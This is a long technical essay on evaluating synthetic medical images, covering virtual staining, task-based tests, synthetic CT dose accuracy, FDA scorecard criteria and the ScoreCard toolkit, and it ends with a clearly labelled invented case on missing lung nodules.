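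Part of the result can be recalculated from the published numbers. For the four fine-tuned sets, the correlation between the modified score and the AJI+ of a program trained on both real and synthetic images is −0.14 with UNI, −0.76 with Virchow and 0.28 with Virchow2. Four points are too few to confirm or refute the result, but the strong positive correlation reported in the paper must depend on results that it does not tabulate.

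The image sets were small too. The test sets had 14 images for MoNuSeg, 10 for TNBC and 21 for the Data Science Bowl, although another passage gives 12, 10 and 65. Only PanNuke had hundreds. With 14 images, the average AJI+ on MoNuSeg has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the gain from adding synthetic images. The precision and recall values for MoNuSeg are all multiples of 1/16, so they were apparently calculated by comparing sets of 16 images.

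Kahaki and colleagues suggest that variety in synthetic training images matters more than the realism of each one. They may be right, but recall and coverage, which measure variety more directly, had correlations of only −0.06 to 0.22 with segmentation quality. The pathology version of the Inception Score isn't yet a sound basis for choosing a generator, but it is worth testing on more datasets.

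Scores also need to be checked for plausibility. The coarse images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel error, of 58.5 decibels. On a scale of 255 grey levels, this means a typical error of 0.3 levels, which is far too small to produce a visible blue cast. The figure would make sense if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1 while the formula assumed a maximum of 255.

### What one pathologist can establish

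In the FDA study, a pathologist recognised carcinoma, connective tissue and inflammatory cells in the synthetic images. This shows that the images contained the expected kinds of structure, but not how often those structures were wrong.

In a blinded test by Alfasly and colleagues, a pathologist with seven years of experience judged 60 real and 60 synthetic patches from three datasets and classified about half correctly. The paper reports the TCGA results in two ways, so the number correct is either 57 or 59. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is roughly 40% to 58%, so this pathologist probably could not do much better than chance on such patches.

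Some pathologists may spot synthetic images that others miss, just as some radiologists in the July 2026 X-ray study spotted far more than others. One pathologist's failure to pick out the synthetic images therefore doesn't show that colleagues would fail too. A single reader who reliably picks them out is enough to prove that visible faults exist. Small patches also give a pathologist little tissue architecture to judge.

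The same pathologist rated the quality of synthetic images about 0.4 points higher than that of real ones on a five-point scale. The gap was wider for nuclear detail on TCGA, where synthetic patches averaged 4.30 and real patches 2.80. If the ratings in each group were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, calling every patch above 3.55 synthetic and the rest real would be right 77% of the time. The pathologist apparently did not treat high quality as a sign that an image was synthetic. Images without the usual cutting and staining flaws may be pleasant to read, but they poorly represent what a laboratory produces.

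The pathologist also flagged 64 of the 120 patches as possibly containing hallucinations, meaning artefacts or unrealistic features. At least four of these were real, since only 60 patches were synthetic. The paper does not report how many of the flagged patches were synthetic, so the figure can't show whether the generator invents structures.

### Virtual staining

In virtual staining, a model computes what tissue would look like after staining. It may start from an image of unstained tissue, or turn an H&E image into one of an antibody stain that marks a particular protein. Evaluators can check the result against a real stain of the same section, because a laboratory can photograph the section unstained, stain it chemically and photograph it again. *Label-Free Whole Slide Virtual Multi-Staining Using Dual-Excitation Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Microscopy* (2025) compared virtual and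 chemical stains in this way.

The evaluator can then match nuclei one by one. If a section has 100 nuclei and the virtual stain leaves out five and adds five that aren't there, the total is still right, but matching reveals ten errors.

*PGVMS* (2026) explains that the real counterpart of a virtual antibody stain often comes from the next slice of the tissue block. The two slices contain different cells, which makes pixel comparisons misleading. Suppose the fine texture in each image has variance $\sigma^2$ and the two textures do not line up with each other. The average squared difference between the images is then $2\sigma^2$, but blurring the virtual image until its texture disappears reduces this to $\sigma^2$, so the worse image gets the better score.

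Comparing a quantity that both slices share avoids this. *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026) uses one fixed segmentation model to measure the proportion of tissue that is collagen in real and virtual slides. This checks the amount of collagen but not the individual fibres.

A similarity score can be nearly meaningless even when the images are aligned. Von Querfurth, Wenckstern and colleagues (2026), in *spora*, tested three published models that predict protein markers from H&E, using four collections of patients' tissue. The average correlations between predicted and measured markers ranged from 0.003 to 0.106. One model had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.60 on a collection where its correlation was 0.004. Large areas without markers may explain this, because two mostly dark images can look alike even if their bright spots are in different places. The models had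 learned from fairly small datasets, so these results mainly show that they transferred badly to new data.

Failures can also concentrate in certain tissues. *UNIStainNet* (2026) reports that the amount of brown antibody dye was badly wrong in 2.1% of image crops showing invasive breast cancer and 25.9% of those showing fat. On a second dataset, where the real and virtual sections lined up less well, the rates were 12.5% and 27.6%.

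The most worrying errors are realistic structures that do not match the tissue. In *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared well-trained staining models with versions whose training they had stopped early. In one lung transplant patient, the chemical stain showed many immune cells, a sign of rejection. An undertrained model's image looked convincing but lacked many of those cells' nuclei, so a pathologist could have concluded that there was no rejection.

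Three pathologists who rated virtual kidney and lung images without seeing the chemical stain accepted some images with errors such as missing cells. They had little chance of noticing these errors, because an image can look plausible without the missing cells. Pixel scores did not solve the problem either, because the values for good and poor models overlapped heavily even when Huang and colleagues calculated them against the chemical stain.

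The detector AQuA repeatedly converts a virtual H&E image back into an image of unstained tissue and then into H&E again. A neural network examines the resulting series for signs of a bad stain. AQuA correctly identified whether an image came from a good or a poor model for 99.8% of about 2,100 kidney images. An image from a good model counted as acceptable even if it lacked a few nuclei, so this accuracy doesn't measure how well AQuA would catch rare errors by a well-trained model, which are the ones a hospital would face.

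Huang and colleagues also found that, on chemically stained slides, neither the number of nuclei nor their average area separated good staining from bad. A match on these two measures is therefore weak evidence of quality.

For clinical use, it matters more whether a virtual stain changes the diagnosis. In *Label-Free Evaluation of Lung and Heart Transplant Biopsies*, diagnoses from virtual and chemical stains agreed in about 80% to 95% of cases. Pathologists also disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier readings, so the natural baseline is how often their diagnoses agree when they read the same chemically stained slide twice.

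Smaller tests can rule out only larger differences. *Artificial intelligence assisted multi-model pathological diagnosis of breast cancer* reports no significant difference between virtual and chemical images when five experts scored 18 pairs on a four-point scale. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of one point, the average difference across 18 pairs is uncertain by about half a point in either direction. The experts also scored staining quality, which can be excellent even in an image with missing cells. *Deep Learning-Enabled Virtual Multiplexed Immunostaining of Label-Free Tissue for Vascular Invasion Assessment* used a more useful test, in which three pathologists viewed 85 virtual and 85 chemical images in random order and judged which cells the stain highlighted, including whether it marked any it should not.

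A virtual stain can make information in the input image easier to see, but it can't add information about that particular piece of tissue. In *Attention-guided and MIL-constrained CycleGAN for high-fidelity virtual p16 and Ki-67 staining*, two pathologists graded precancerous changes of the cervix with 68% accuracy from H&E alone and 75% with virtual antibody stains added. They read the same slides under both conditions, so familiarity may account for some of the gain. If the H&E image contains no trace of a protein, the model can only fill in what was typical in its training data, and the result will look as convincing as a real stain.

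## Testing the images on the task they are meant for

Comparing the diagnoses from virtual and chemical stains tests images by what a pathologist can do with them. An evaluator can test synthetic scans in the same way, often with a computer program in place of the pathologist. There are four common designs:

| Design | Compare with | What a good result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
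| Train a program on synthetic scans, test it on real ones | The same program trained on real scans | Synthetic scans can replace real ones for this task | Faults in features the program does not use |
| Add synthetic scans to real training data | Real scans alone, with ordinary augmentation such as rotation | The synthetic scans add something useful | Faults that the real scans outweigh |
| Run a program trained on real scans over synthetic ones | The same program on new real scans | The program responds similarly to both | Faults the program ignores |
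| Measure a clinical quantity, such as organ volume or radiation dose | The same measurement on real scans | That quantity is right | Everything that does not affect it |

The real test scans, like reference scans, must come from patients the generator was not trained on. Otherwise a program trained on synthetic scans may have learned from copies of its own test cases.

The right design depends on the purpose. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) distinguishes three aims: sharing a stand-in for private data, improving a model's training, and making statistical estimates more precise. The first design suits data sharing, and the second suits training.

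The third aim is harder to achieve. Suppose a generator learns from 100 patients whose tumours have an average volume of 30 cm³ and a standard deviation of 20 cm³, which gives the average a standard error of 2 cm³. Generating 10,000 synthetic tumours seems to shrink this to 0.2 cm³, but if those 100 patients happened to have unusually large tumours, the synthetic ones will be too large as well. More synthetic images cannot correct this unless the generator also learned from other data.

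### What an observer can detect

Task-based image quality measures how well an observer can make decisions from an image. The observer can be a radiologist, a program or a formula. A simple task is to decide whether a lesion is present at a known place on a uniform background.

Suppose the lesion covers $n$ pixels and is brighter than the background by $c$, and each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best strategy is to average the $n$ pixels and compare the result with a cut-off. Averaging reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the separation between images with and without the lesion is

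$$d' = \frac{c\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

A lesion of 25 pixels that is 4 HU brighter than its surroundings, in noise of 10 HU, has a $d'$ of 2 and an AUC of 0.92. If a model smooths the scan, reducing the noise to 2 HU and the lesion's contrast to 0.4 HU, the typical pixel error, compared with a noise-free image, falls from 10 HU to 2 HU. But $d'$ falls to 1 and the AUC to 0.76, so the image with the smaller pixel error is worse for finding the lesion.

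A synthetic lesion can also be too easy to find. If synthetic lesions are 8 HU brighter than the background and real ones are only 4 HU brighter, the AUC on synthetic images is 0.998. A program trained on the synthetic lesions would put its cut-off halfway, at 4 HU, and detect 98% of them, but only 50% of real lesions. A program trained on real lesions would put its cut-off at 2 HU and detect 84% of real lesions. It would raise more false alarms (16% compared with 2%), but missing half the lesions is usually worse. The evaluator should therefore check that performance on synthetic images matches performance on real ones, rather than look for the highest score.

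### Tumours with edges that were too sharp

Something similar seems to have happened in a study of synthetic CT and MRI. Ferreira, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy*, trained GANs and diffusion models on about 1,000 CT scans of head and neck cancer and 1,000 MRI scans of brain tumours. They then trained segmentation programs on the synthetic scans alone and tested them on real scans from 195 CT and 251 MRI cases. The table gives Dice scores for the best synthetic set in each task:

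| Structure | Trained on real scans | Trained on synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Head and neck tumour, CT | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Spine, CT | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Jaw bones, CT | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Wider set of bones, including ribs and collarbones, CT | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The synthetic CT tumours were nearly useless for training, although the usual image scores looked good. The reported average pixel error was below 0.4 HU, and the structural similarity score was close to the 0.36 reported for real scans.

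Both scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers had rescaled the scans to run from −1 to 1, and the error of 0.4 is probably in those units rather than in HU, which would make it 80 HU for the tumour scans. An error of 0.4 HU would be far smaller than ordinary CT noise. The structural similarity score apparently measured how alike the scans within each set were, so a match suggests that the synthetic set was about as varied as the real one, but not that its tumours were correct.

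The synthetic CT tumours had sharper borders than real ones. Ferreira and colleagues examined the first layers of the segmentation programs and found that the programs had learned to rely on those borders. Real head and neck tumours blend into the surrounding tissue, so the programs lost them within a few layers. Bone has a sharp border in real scans too, which probably explains why training on synthetic bone worked much better. On the wider set of bones, however, programs confused left with right and sometimes gave several ribs the same label.

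Agreement between real and synthetic radiomic features seemed to predict the tumour results. Of 1,065 features, 85% had a concordance of at least 0.75 between real and synthetic tumours on MRI, compared with 25% on CT, where 448 features fell below 0.5. The researchers conclude that radiomic agreement is a better guide to usefulness than pixel error. Bone does not fit this pattern, because none of its features reached 0.75 and 1,063 fell below 0.5, yet the programs for the spine and jaw did nearly as well as those trained on real scans.

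One possible explanation is that concordance requires each synthetic image to have a real counterpart. The MRI generators received a mask showing the dead, swollen and contrast-enhancing parts of a real tumour, which determines much of the tumour's appearance. The CT mask showed only the tumour's outline. The diffusion models that generated the CT anatomy received no map of the bones, so even a perfect generator could not be expected to reproduce a particular patient's skeleton. The low concordance for bone is therefore weak evidence about how realistic the bones were, and some of the gap between MRI and CT tumours could have the same cause. Comparing the distributions of features in real and synthetic images would have been fairer.

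### Checking organs and running virtual trials

A virtual trial tests a medical AI program on synthetic patients. Such trials are appealing because developers can create large test sets on demand, including rare cases (*Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging*, 2024). But they are useful only if the program makes the same errors on synthetic patients as on real ones.

Killeen, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* with a diffusion model that generates full-body CT scans for a given sex, age, height and weight. They trained it on scans of 798 deceased people. The model generates a map of the organs together with each scan, and this map turned out to be important. FID was slightly better without it (10.07 compared with 10.26), but the researchers found that images with a low FID could lack basic anatomical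 structures.

To check the anatomy, the researchers used the same segmentation program to outline the organs in real and synthetic scans. The average correlation between the two was 0.911 for organ volumes and 0.956 for the positions of organ centres.

These values are high, but they could hide a serious error in one organ. The model's maps have 16 organ groups, and if the volume figure is an average over those groups, 15 of them could have a correlation of 0.97 and the last only 0.03. An ordinary correlation also ignores constant errors, so it could be 1 for the spleen even if every synthetic spleen were twice the right size.

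Pooling all the organs into one correlation would not solve the problem, because large organs dominate it. Suppose the real volumes are 4,000 cm³ for the lungs, 1,500 for the liver, 700 for the heart, 300 for the kidneys and 200 for the spleen. If the synthetic spleen is twice as large as the real one and the other organs match, the correlation is still 0.999. The evaluator should instead report each organ's volume difference in cubic centimetres, next to its real-to-real baseline. Even correct volumes and positions would not guarantee correct shapes. Killeen and colleagues saw distorted arm bones and faulty connections in the ribs and intestines.

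For the virtual trial, the researchers built a program with a known weakness. It estimated body fat from two CT slices, and they chose training patients whose body fat closely followed their body volume, which allowed the program to use volume as a shortcut. Its average error was 1.20 percentage points on real patients with the same pattern and 3.66 on real patients with a different pattern, which is above the 3 points the researchers consider significant.

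They then generated synthetic patients with the same sex, age, height and weight as each group. The program's average error was below 2 points for the first group and above 3 for the second, so the virtual trial correctly showed that the program would do worse on the second group. A standard alternative, reweighting the errors from the first group to resemble the second, predicted an error of only 1.31 points. The virtual trial also revealed the weakness of a similar program for muscle mass, whose error on real patients rose from 1.43 to 5.54 points.

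This is good evidence that synthetic patients can reveal a large error, though there were only 75 real patients in each group. The full spread of errors in synthetic patients closely matched that in real patients only after the researchers discarded synthetic patients whose body composition did not fit the group. A hospital that knew only its patients' age, sex, height and weight could not discard patients this way. The researchers had also introduced the weakness themselves, and it concerned body composition, which depends strongly on the characteristics they gave the generator. A program that fails on small lung nodules would be a much harder test.

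### Does a smaller pixel error mean a more accurate radiation dose?

Radiotherapy researchers can directly test whether synthetic CT is useful, because software can calculate the dose on both the real and the synthetic scan. The largest comparisons come from the SynthRAD challenges, in which teams generate synthetic CT from MRI or cone-beam CT (a lower-quality scan taken on the treatment machine). *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2025 challenge, which used scans from 2,362 patients at five European centres.

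The organisers planned photon (X-ray) and proton treatments on each real CT and then recalculated the same plans on the synthetic CT. To compare the doses, they used the gamma index. For a point $r$ in the synthetic scan and every point $r'$ in the real one,

$$\gamma(r) = \min_{r'} \sqrt{\frac{|r-r'|^2}{(2\text{ mm})^2} + \frac{\left(D_{\text{syn}}(r) - D_{\text{real}}(r')\right)^2}{(2\%)^2}}.$$

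A point passes if $\gamma$ is at most 1. Where the dose is uniform, an error of 3% gives a $\gamma$ of 1.5 and fails. At the steep edge of a beam, the same error passes if the correct dose lies 1 mm away. The pass rate is the share of points that pass, so a pass rate of 98% can still leave a cluster of failures in the tumour or spinal cord. The organisers therefore also compared doses in the tumour region and in three nearby organs.

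Pixel error and dose error can disagree because a beam adds up errors along its path. Suppose a proton beam crosses 200 mm of soft tissue, where 10 HU corresponds to a density difference of about 1%:

| Error in the synthetic CT | Average pixel error | Shift in where the protons stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 HU too high in the first half, 50 HU too low in the second | 50 HU | About 0 mm |
| 20 HU too high everywhere | 20 HU | About 4 mm |

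Protons deliver most of their dose just before they stop, so a shift of 4 mm could leave part of a tumour untreated. The same shift would change a photon dose at that depth by only about 2%. Accordingly, the best MRI-based entries in the challenge had pass rates of 98% to 99% for photons but only about 82% to 85% for protons.

The two challenges produced different results on whether image similarity predicts dose accuracy. The report on the 2023 challenge, *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (2024), found no significant correlation. For 2025, Rogowski and colleagues found moderate correlations and concluded that image quality alone cannot replace a dose calculation. The challenges covered different anatomy, with brain and pelvis in 2023 and head and neck, chest and abdomen in 2025. They also aligned the scans differently. According to *When Misalignment Becomes Supervision*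 (2026), the 2023 evaluation only shifted and rotated the scans, while the 2025 evaluation also warped them to correct for differences in posture and organ position.

The last-ranked team in the MRI task had an average pixel error of 146 HU, less than half the 309 HU of a baseline that treated the whole body as water. Yet the team's proton pass rate was 55%, lower than the baseline's 60%.

Image similarity may be a better guide in some settings. Yip, Li and Li, in *Clinical validation of MR‐generated synthetic CT by MRCAT for brain tumor radiotherapy*, found a significant correlation between image quality and dose accuracy. The skull keeps the brain in nearly the same shape between scans, so misalignment probably distorts the comparison less than in the abdomen.

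The reference CT can also be wrong. In *Cycle-consistent Generative Adversarial Network Synthetic CT for MR-only Adaptive Radiation Therapy* (2023), the synthetic CT correctly showed air bubbles visible in the patient's MRI. The real CT, taken at another time and warped to fit, did not show them. Those correct bubbles would count as errors in both the pixel comparison and the dose comparison.

### A score that works across generators but not within them

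The 2025 correlations are stronger if we compare the teams' averages. For the 12 ranked teams in the MRI task, the published averages give rank correlations of 0.92 for photons and 0.99 for protons between low pixel error and a high pass rate. The moderate correlations in the report were therefore presumably calculated from individual patients. Pixel error was good for identifying the better methods but less reliable for predicting whether a given patient's dose would be right.

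Assuming that a relationship between group averages also holds within each group is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose an evaluator uses three generators to produce extra training data for four datasets each:

| Generator | Quality scores | Change in a classifier's accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45, 45, 55, 55 | −4, 0, −4, 0 |
| B | 55, 55, 65, 65 | −2, +2, −2, +2 |
| C | 65, 65, 75, 75 | 0, +4, 0, +4 |

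The correlation between the score and usefulness is 0.54 over all 12 results but exactly zero within each generator. The score therefore helps to choose generator C over A, but not to predict which datasets would benefit from C's images. Even the choice between generators rests on only three averages, and two unrelated measures would put three generators in the same order one time in six.

A study by García-Hidalgo and colleagues in *European Radiology* (June 2026) found this pattern in practice, according to OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation*. The researchers used three generators on 50 public datasets and compared five quality scores with the change in a model's performance under simulated external validation. The scores correlated moderately with that change when the researchers combined the generators, but not within any single generator. Choosing the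 generator by its quality score also gave worse results than training on real data alone, which could happen if even the highest-scoring generator's data slightly harmed performance on average.

These generators produced tables of radiomic features without making any images, so the study does not show that FID or FRD fails in the same way for scans. The statistical problem can arise with any score, however. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, link radiomic agreement to tumour segmentation by comparing MRI with CT, which also differ in how hard tumours are to segment. FRD's correlations with task performance also come from comparing different models, six per task. To test a score properly, the evaluator should produce several synthetic datasets with each generator, for example from different stages of training, and calculate the score's correlation with task performance separately for each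 generator.

### What a task result does not cover

A task result applies to one task, one program and one group of test patients. The synthetic CT scans that were adequate for outlining the spine were useless for outlining tumours. A different segmentation program might have relied less on the sharp borders and done better with the same images. The real test scans in that study came from the same public collections as the training scans, so the results may not hold at another hospital. Some faults have little effect on the task result. When Deo and colleagues replaced real brain scans with copies, their segmentation score barely changed.

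Adding synthetic data can also improve the average while making the results worse for a small group. Suppose 95% of patients have a common type of tumour and 5% have a rare one:

| | Dice before | Dice after adding synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|
| Common type | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Rare type | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All patients | 0.795 | 0.804 |

This could happen if the generator rarely produces the rare type, or produces inaccurate images of it. In a test set of 200 patients, only about ten would have it. If Dice scores for the rare type vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average for ten patients has a standard error of about 0.06. Ten patients would probably be enough to detect a fall of 0.2 in the average, but too few to detect a fall of 0.05. An evaluator who cares about the rare type therefore needs to collect extra real test cases of it. Synthetic cases from the same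 generator would not be suitable, because they could contain the same fault.

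## Combining the tests into a judgement

Every test described so far misses some serious faults, so an evaluator needs several tests and a rule for combining the results. The safest rule is to require a synthetic set to pass every test that matters for its intended use. Averaging the results can hide a disqualifying fault. If a set of lung scans scores 0.95 on nine checks but 0 on a tenth that tests whether the lesions are present, the average is still 0.86.

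### The order of work

Health policy researchers at Duke University (2025) suggest defining synthetic data by their use in a specific context. An evaluation should start with the use too:

1. State the use and list the faults that would rule it out.
2. Choose a test that can detect each of those faults, and set the largest acceptable difference.
3. Run cheap checks on the whole set, such as intensity, texture, a Fréchet distance and a search for copied patients.
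4. Check single images against anatomical rules and their labels, then repeat the checks for each subgroup.
5. Ask expert readers what the images show.
6. Try the images on their task.

Failing a cheap check can be enough to reject a set of images, but passing is not enough to approve it. If every CT scan is 50 HU too bright and the use depends on density, there is no reason to pay radiologists to read the scans. Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting*, also recommend starting with the data themselves. A task test tends to reveal problems late, after someone has trained a program on the images, and the cause may remain unclear. Zamzmi and colleagues would run the task test before the expert review, which makes sense if computing time costs less than radiologists' time.

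The evaluator should also look at about 50 random images at the start. If 5% of the images have an obvious fault, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% have a fault, the chance is about 40%.

An evaluator who chooses the margins after seeing the results can easily pick ones that the image set will pass. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If an unacceptable set has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a developer tests ten such sets, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reserving one group of real patients for a single final test avoids this.

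Requiring a pass on every test also means rejecting some good image sets. If a good set has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time. The evaluator can reduce these rejections by using more images or by dropping tests for faults that would not affect the images' intended use.

### Which tests detect which faults

| Fault | Tests that can detect it | Tests that usually miss it |
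|---|---|---|
| CT scans slightly too bright | Mean HU in a known tissue | Expert readers; any feature computed after rescaling each image |
| Blur or missing noise | Texture features; standard deviation in a uniform patch | Standard deviation of the whole image; average pixel error |
| Organ mirrored or in the wrong place | Anatomical measurements; expert readers | Histogram and most texture features |
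| Small lesions missing | Lesion counts by size; features inside the lesion outline | Histogram or Fréchet distance of the whole image |
| Impossible anatomy in a few images | Anatomical rules; a search for outliers | Averages; Fréchet distance; a small reader study |
| Label does not match the image | Readers or a classifier asked about the finding | Real-or-synthetic tests; Fréchet distance |
| Features combined wrongly | Correlation tables; a suitable classifier | Tests of one feature at a time |
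| Rare kinds of patient missing | Counts and coverage for each subgroup | Readers viewing single images; average task performance |
| Training patients copied | A search for near copies, tested on planted ones | Fréchet distance; realism ratings; segmentation performance |

A test in the last column may still detect an extreme case. If a generator left out half the lungs, for example, the histogram would change. To find out whether the test detects a moderate fault, the evaluator can plant that fault in real scans and run the test on them.

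### The seven criteria

The most developed framework for reporting such results comes from researchers at the FDA. Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation*, propose seven criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | Real and synthetic data have similar distributions | FID |
| Coverage | The set includes the variety found in real patients | Recall |
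| Constraint | The data respect known limits, such as the number of nipples on a breast | Share of images that break a rule |
| Completeness | The data include everything the task needs, such as annotations | Share of required fields filled in |
| Consistency | Quality is similar across subgroups, batches and time | Variance of quality scores between groups |
| Comprehension | Users can understand how the developer made the data | Rating of the documentation |
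| Compliance | The data follow privacy rules and file standards | Risk of re-identifying a patient |

Zamzmi and colleagues do not want developers to optimise one measure at the expense of the others. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The "Fréchet hacking" experiments on photographs are an example of this.

Some of the suggested measures need careful interpretation. One measure of coverage is the volume of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the images in feature space. With a single feature, this is the range. If real values run from 0 to 10 and synthetic ones from 2 to 8, the synthetic set has too little variety. Adding one badly wrong image with a value of 20 triples the synthetic range from 6 to 18, so a larger hull does not always mean better coverage. Zamzmi and colleagues note that such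 measures should increase only within limits.

They also call congruence a necessary first step. This is reasonable for a set meant to represent ordinary patients, but a developer may generate many cases of a rare disease for training. Such a set should differ from the general population, so the evaluator should compare real and synthetic images within each disease group instead.

### What the ScoreCard toolkit found

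Kahaki and colleagues turned most of this framework into free software, the ScoreCard toolkit, which they described in November 2026. It calculates measures for five of the criteria and includes a checklist for comprehension, but leaves compliance to the dataset's provider. Compliance covers privacy, including the copying of real patients' images, so an evaluator who uses ScoreCard needs to search for copies separately.

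The researchers tried the toolkit on three kinds of image:

| Synthetic set | Cosine similarity | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Earth mover's distance | Overlap of outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, coarse model | 0.311 | 0.555 | 0.274 | 0.231 |
| Tissue, fine-tuned model | 0.803 | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.650 |
| Mammograms, GAN trained on Vietnamese patients | 0.784 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.410 |
| Mammograms, diffusion model trained on Swedish patients | 0.902 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.758 |
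| Head CT with contrast agent | 0.032 | 0.956 | 0.346 | low |

Higher values are better for cosine similarity and overlap. Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and, on the usual scale, 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Earth mover's distance is another name for the Wasserstein distance. For the last column, the software plots the features in two dimensions, outlines each set and divides the area the outlines share by the total area they cover.

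The toolkit clearly separated the two tissue sets, which came from versions of the group's own generator. It also showed that about 44% of the metadata values were missing for the synthetic tissue images, compared with 12% for the real ones. The missing values would matter to someone checking results by patient age, but not if they needed only the images and their nuclear outlines.

The evidence for the quality of the fine-tuned tissue images is weaker than it looks from the table. The reference set had only 16 images, and the researchers made ten synthetic images from the nuclear outlines of each one, so the shapes and positions of the nuclei were likely to match however good or bad the generator was. The researchers also did not separate training images from test images, because they wanted to demonstrate the software.

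A related problem is that the constraint results could reflect too little variety in the synthetic images, since a thousand copies of one average image would stay within every range. For individual features, about 1% to 5% of the synthetic images fell outside the range of the real ones. If each range came from the 16 whole images, 12% of new real images would be expected to fall outside it, so the synthetic images would be closer to the reference set than new patients' images should be.

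The mammography comparison used real images from the United States. Even a perfect imitation of Vietnamese or Swedish mammograms might differ from the American ones, because the patients and machines differ. Kahaki and colleagues mention regional differences as a possible explanation for the GAN's lower coverage. Comparing real Vietnamese and real Swedish mammograms with the American mammograms would show how much of each gap comes from the generator.

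The head CT images came from a physics simulation rather than a neural network. The researchers simulated 1,000 scans with contrast agent, which makes the arteries bright, and 1,000 without it. They compared both sets with 1,800 real scans that used contrast agent, and calculated similarity scores from mean intensity alone. The set without contrast agent had almost no similarity to the real scans. This result is a useful check on the software, because the arteries in that set were supposed to be darker.

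The low score for the simulated scans with contrast agent is harder to interpret. Mean intensity depends on the dose and timing of the injection and does not measure the shape of the arteries. A program that looks for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) needs that shape to be right. ScoreCard can measure the radius, curvature and number of bends of a vessel, but the researchers did not use these features for the scores. A good or poor score therefore does not show whether the simulated arteries have the right shape.

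Nobody has yet shown that ScoreCard results predict how well synthetic images work in practice. Kahaki and colleagues are still analysing this, and they state that their results do not establish any of the sets as suitable for a clinical task. For now, the toolkit is most useful for running quick checks and reporting them in a standard form.

The researchers also decline to set a universal pass mark. They argue that the meaning of a score depends on the image type, the features, the intended use and the clinical importance of what the features measure. Their results support this. The fine-tuned tissue images and the GAN's mammograms have almost the same cosine similarity (0.803 and 0.784), but the first figure comes from hand-designed features and the second from a neural network trained on general images, so the similar scores do not mean that the two sets are equally good.

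### What regulators have decided

The seven criteria and ScoreCard come from the FDA's research side, and the agency has not adopted them as policy. FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* describes a research programme with a project on evaluating synthetic data "beyond similarity metrics", and Kahaki and colleagues state that their findings do not necessarily represent the agency's official position. A company that gets good ScoreCard results therefore cannot assume that the FDA will accept its data.

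The closest thing to a policy is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. Under the draft, a company that uses synthetic data to support an application should explain in full how it generated the data and why they are fit for purpose. The section on data management sets no minimum score. Finalising the guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even final guidance of this kind is not binding.

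In the same draft, the FDA defines synthetic data as generally containing no "real or specific information about individuals". A near copy of a patient's scan does not fit this definition, and a synthetic tumour inserted into a real scan fits it poorly. The agency also recommends that test data generally come from different hospitals than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A generator trained at one hospital would represent only that hospital, however many scans it produced.

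On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) also released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that themselves use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. The FDA accepted comments on it until 19 October.

In the UK, an expert group convened by the medicines regulator (MHRA) and the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, has published principles for companies. Its report, *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues), emphasises fidelity, representativeness and transparency, but is not official MHRA guidance.

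### An invented case: the missing nodules

Suppose a company wants to use its 2,000 synthetic chest CT scans to train and test a program that finds lung nodules in screening. The company and all the results below are invented.

The generator received a list of nodules to draw in each scan, with their positions and diameters, and these lists also serve as labels. Small nodules matter in screening because a new or growing one can be an early cancer. The evaluator therefore decides in advance to reject the set for any use in which nodules missing from the images would cause errors. The evaluator also sets two margins. Average lung density must be within 10 HU of the real value, and for each nodule size, the share that a detection program finds must be within 5 percentage points of the share it finds in real scans.

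The synthetic scans do well on the simple checks. The evaluator has scans from 2,000 real patients that the developer did not use for training. The synthetic lungs are 2 HU less dense on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.1 HU less dense to 0.1 HU denser, and the histograms match. The Fréchet distance between 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic scans is 2.1, within the 1.9 to 2.3 range found between random halves of the real set. In a search for copies, the synthetic scans match training patients no more closely than they match other patients.

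Next, the evaluator erases every nodule below 6 mm from half of the real scans. The Fréchet distance between the two halves barely changes, so a low distance is no evidence that synthetic scans contain small nodules. A matching histogram is no evidence either, because erasing a 5 mm nodule lowers average lung density by only about 0.01 HU, while real patients' averages can differ by tens of HU.

The fault appears when the evaluator checks the labels by size. A detection program trained on real scans searches for nodules at the listed positions:

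| Diameter | Found in real scans | Found in synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to under 6 mm | 78% | 11% |
| 6 to under 10 mm | 91% | 90% |
| 10 mm or more | 96% | 95% |

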